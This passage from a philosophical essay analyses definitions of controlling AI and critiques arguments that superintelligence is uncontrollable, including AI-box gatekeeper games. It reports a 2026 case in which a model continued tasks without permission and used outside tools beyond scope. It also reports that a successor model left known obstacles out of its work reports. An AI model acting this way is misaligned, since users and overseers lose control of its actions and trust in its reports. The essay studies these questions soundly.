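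He says much less about implicit and aligned control, which he places between the two extremes and treats as trading control for safety. This is a serious gap, because taxi drivers, assistants and army captains all work in that middle range.

Whether safety and control trade off depends on the definition of control. Suppose a passenger feels sick and tells the car to stop. On the literal version of the strict definition, a car that drives another 200 metres to the shoulder has disobeyed her, so she has less control over it than over one that stops immediately in the fast lane. Dennett's definition concerns whether she can put the car into the state she wants. She wants to be at the side of the road, so on this definition she has more control over the car that pulls over, which is also the safer one.

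The rest stop is a worse guess, since it may be ten miles away. But as with the taxi driver, she loses control only if she objects and the car drives on. Yampolskiy says the car that goes to the gym is in control, which is right if it would keep going despite her objections. If it would turn round as soon as she complained, it is more like the assistant who fetched an unwanted passport form.

### Limits that last as long as the machine

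Rudnick argues that controlling a superintelligence isn't just difficult but logically impossible for humans. In outline, his argument is:

1. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human.
2. Anyone who controls a superintelligence can limit what it does.
3. Anyone who can limit what a superintelligence does is at least as intelligent as it is.
4. So a human who controlled a superintelligence would be at least as intelligent as it is, which contradicts the definition.

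The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument depends on whether a limiter has to be as intelligent as what it limits. Rudnick accepts that this requirement doesn't hold in general, since the fungus limits the ant. He claims that it holds only for superintelligences, and concedes that nobody really knows why they should be an exception.

He offers some support from two games in which Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box, communicating only by text with a gatekeeper who would earn $10 for keeping him in. Both gatekeepers let him out. This is a good reason not to rely on a lone gatekeeper, but two games can't show that every gatekeeper must give in, which a claim of logical impossibility requires.

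Rudnick also compares control to chess. A human can't beat the best chess program in a fair game, and he thinks controlling a superintelligence would be a similar game, played across the whole world with only the laws of physics as rules. But chess players start with equal forces. A champion who starts a queen ahead can beat a program that would beat him from an equal start. The people who build a machine also choose its starting position, including its hardware, what it is connected to and when it is switched on. They may well lose that advantage later, but the result depends on the starting position as well as on which side is cleverer.

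Rudnick considers two objections himself. The first is that people could give an AI a goal before it became more intelligent than they are, and the AI could keep that goal as it improved. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrate this with Gandhi, who didn't want to kill people. He would refuse to press a button that would make him want to, because by his present values the result would be terrible. An AI that cared about human happiness would have the same reason to keep its goal. The second objection is that a superintelligence might agree to a request not to harm humans. In both cases, less intelligent beings would have limited a more intelligent one.

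Rudnick replies that these limits aren't *significant*, because a significant limit has to result from human intervention and last as long as the AI does. An AI can withdraw its consent, and an early goal might not last. A cosmic ray could flip a bit in a computer's memory and change the AI's goal, just as brain damage could change Gandhi's values.

This requires permanence, which is different from exact obedience. A duck that has been pinioned, meaning that the end of one wing has been removed, can never fly again, even if it ignores everything its owner says. Conversely, a machine might carry out all and only its owner's instructions for fifty years and then stop obeying. The owner would have had strict control of it for those fifty years, but never significant control in Rudnick's sense.

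Ordinary control rarely lasts that long, and people don't expect it to. A driver controls a hired car until she returns it, and a rider controls a horse until she gets off. Most employees can resign, so on Rudnick's view of consent their employers have never significantly controlled them. The cases where control does last that long are mostly like the duck, where someone has permanently reduced what the controlee can do. These cases involve very little direction.

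The reply also switches between a limit that lasts and a limit that people can know will last. Rudnick needs the second, because he claims that there is no possible world in which humans control a superintelligence. In some possible world, no cosmic ray strikes and the early goal lasts as long as the machine. That limit results from human intervention and is permanent, so it meets his stated conditions, even though nobody could have been sure beforehand that it would last.

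If Rudnick requires a guarantee instead, making the controller more intelligent doesn't help. He allows that a still more intelligent machine could control a superintelligence, but a cosmic ray could strike that machine too. By this standard, nobody can control anything that might outlast the controls, even something less intelligent than themselves.

### From "not fully" to "not at all"

Daily Philosophy's *The Uncontrollability of AI*, a short popular version of Yampolskiy's argument, seems to equivocate on "control", using the word in one sense in its premises and in another in its conclusion. Yampolskiy begins with the view that AI "could never be fully controlled". He later writes that "no version of human control over AI is achievable", yet near the end he recommends a balance between human control and AI autonomy as our best chance. If no version of control were achievable, there would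 be nothing to balance. His opening claim is about complete control and the later one is about any control at all. He needs a further argument to get from one to the other, because control can be partial, as a rider's control over a horse is.

The same problem affects some of the evidence in Yampolskiy's longer paper. He quotes Ashby's point that a regulator that works by correcting errors can never be 100 per cent efficient, because it needs some error to respond to. Thermostats have this limit too, so it can't show that AI is uncontrollable in any sense in which room temperature is controllable.

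When von Wendt and Ellen summarised the paper on the forum LessWrong, one reader made a similar complaint. The reader accepted that controlling a superintelligence would be very hard, but thought the arguments relied on unusual meanings of the key terms. They also objected that Yampolskiy had attacked two extreme cases and dismissed everything in between without showing that none of it could work.

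This is only partly fair to the longer paper, where Yampolskiy words the claim more carefully. He thinks some types of control are likely to be possible in certain situations, but that "partial control is insufficient in most cases". Here he distinguishes weaker control from strict control and claims that the weaker kind isn't enough. But this is a separate, hedged claim, and his proofs about complete control don't support it. We also need to know what partial control is insufficient for, and how partial it is, since the term covers both a rider who can turn her horse but not stop it and one whose horse shies once an hour.

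His main reason is that where the survival of humanity is concerned, "there is no such thing as partial safety". Yet he also says that people could trade some of a system's capability for some control, and that the result could be very beneficial with only "a limited degree of risk". Von Wendt and Ellen's summary ends with a similar claim, that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts. If a machine poses a limited risk that people can work to reduce, it is surely partially safe.

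The charge of equivocation removes a bad reason for thinking that weaker control of a superintelligence is impossible, but it doesn't show that it is possible. Some of Yampolskiy's other evidence may count against weaker control too. He cites a theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby that, roughly, the best simple regulator of a system has to be a model of that system, and he argues that people can't model a superintelligence. A rider doesn't need a complete model of her horse, but she has to know that it is likely to shy at puddles. If people understood a machine so poorly that they couldn't foresee or later recognise even its largest deviations, they would have little control over it on any of the looser accounts except Chin and colleagues', on which they might still control what they care about by some other means.

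### When one deviation could be the last

The best defence of the strict definition begins with what is at stake. Most control that tolerates disobedience depends on correcting it. The rider brings her horse back to the path, and the employer asks again for the errand her assistant forgot. If a single deviation killed everybody, nobody would be left to correct it. Yampolskiy says people will get only one chance at the hardest version of the control problem, although they may get several at the easier ones. Rudnick makes the same point about existential risks in general, citing Bostrom's remark that they leave no opportunity to learn from errors.

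Average reliability can be very misleading when a single failure could be catastrophic. Suppose an AI system performs a million important actions a day, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. The system is extremely reliable by most standards, but the chance of a catastrophe is about one in a thousand each day and, if the risks are independent, about 97 per cent over ten years.

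So the defender is right that a high success rate may not be enough. If the risk of catastrophe stays at 1 per cent a year, the chance of one within a century is about 63 per cent. But that doesn't mean the risk has to be zero, or that a limit has to come with a guarantee. If the annual risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the total risk never reaches 2 per cent, however long the system runs. People would have to keep improving their safeguards quickly, but they could keep the total risk low without making a catastrophe impossible in any given year.

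The argument also concerns only deviations that can't be corrected. A system that fails to send an email breaks the "all" condition, and one that fixes a spelling mistake without being asked breaks the "only" condition, but neither does lasting harm. A perfectly obedient system, however, could cause a catastrophe by following a foolish or malicious order. Exact obedience is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding irreversible harm.

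The defender may reply that nobody can tell in advance which deviations will turn out to be irreversible. An AI that changes one line of a power station's software may think the change is as trivial as correcting a spelling mistake. If people can't list the dangerous acts, it may be safest to forbid everything they haven't asked for. I think this is the best reason for the "only" condition, and it is a strong one for a system with access to things like power stations. Like a babysitter forbidden to use her judgement, such a system couldn't handle unforeseen emergencies, but its controllers might sensibly accept that.

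However, this is a reason for imposing a strict rule on a dangerous system, not for thinking that "control" *means* exact obedience. An eye surgeon needs much more control over her hand than a tailor does, but that doesn't mean the tailor has none. Similarly, someone can hold that people should not build a superintelligence unless they have far more control over it than anyone has ever had over a horse or an employee. That is a strict standard of safety, and shutdown instructability is one attempt to state such a standard for a single crucial instruction.

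The difference between a strict definition of control and a strict standard of safety matters when a system falls short. The strict definition puts a system that disobeys once a year in the same category as one that never obeys, just as it did with the horse that shied and the horse that bolted. Under a strict standard of safety, both systems may be unfit to use, but the first is much closer to meeting the standard, and anyone deciding which safeguards to pay for needs to know that.

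### GPT-6.1 Astra and the "only" condition

In September 2026, OpenAI applied something like the "only" condition to one of its own models, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*, the company confirmed that, after internal tests, it had dropped its plan to release the model in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". She said it also fell short in how it told users about the work it had done.

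Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* explains the problem with scope. The model would continue with a task without asking the user's permission, and would sometimes use outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Suppose a user asks a model to find out why her company's website is slow. Reading the website's code is an ordinary way to do this. Uploading the code to an outside service for analysis might answer her question just as well, but she may have good reasons to keep it private. The scope reading of the "only" condition allows the model to read the code but forbids it from uploading it.

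OpenAI didn't want a model that did as little as possible either. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on what the company calls "laziness", and Jain described a trade-off between avoiding it and staying within scope when a task runs into difficulties. A lazy model breaks the "all" condition because it gives up and leaves instructions undone, while a model that will do anything to finish breaks the "only" condition. The strict definition requires a model to meet both conditions perfectly, whereas Jain was looking for "the right line" between the two failures.

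The standard was also a matter of degree. OpenAI had released the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, earlier that month. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that this model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it received about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. It still received some, so by the strict definition OpenAI controlled neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-6.1 Astra over those tests as a whole. The definition therefore can't explain why the company released one and held back the other.

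OpenAI exercised control over GPT-6.1 Astra by withholding it from the public. This didn't depend on the model's obedience, much as a jailer can keep a disobedient prisoner in a cell. It is weak evidence about a superintelligence, which might be able to escape, but it shows that a developer can have too little control over a model's behavior to release it and still have enough to withhold it.

Nearly two months later, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company's tests found that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) adds that OpenAI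 was investigating the cause. An omission like this needn't break either condition of the strict definition, since a model could do all and only what its user asked without mentioning that half the data was missing. The user would then have no reason to check the result or change her instructions, so she would have less control over the work than she thought.
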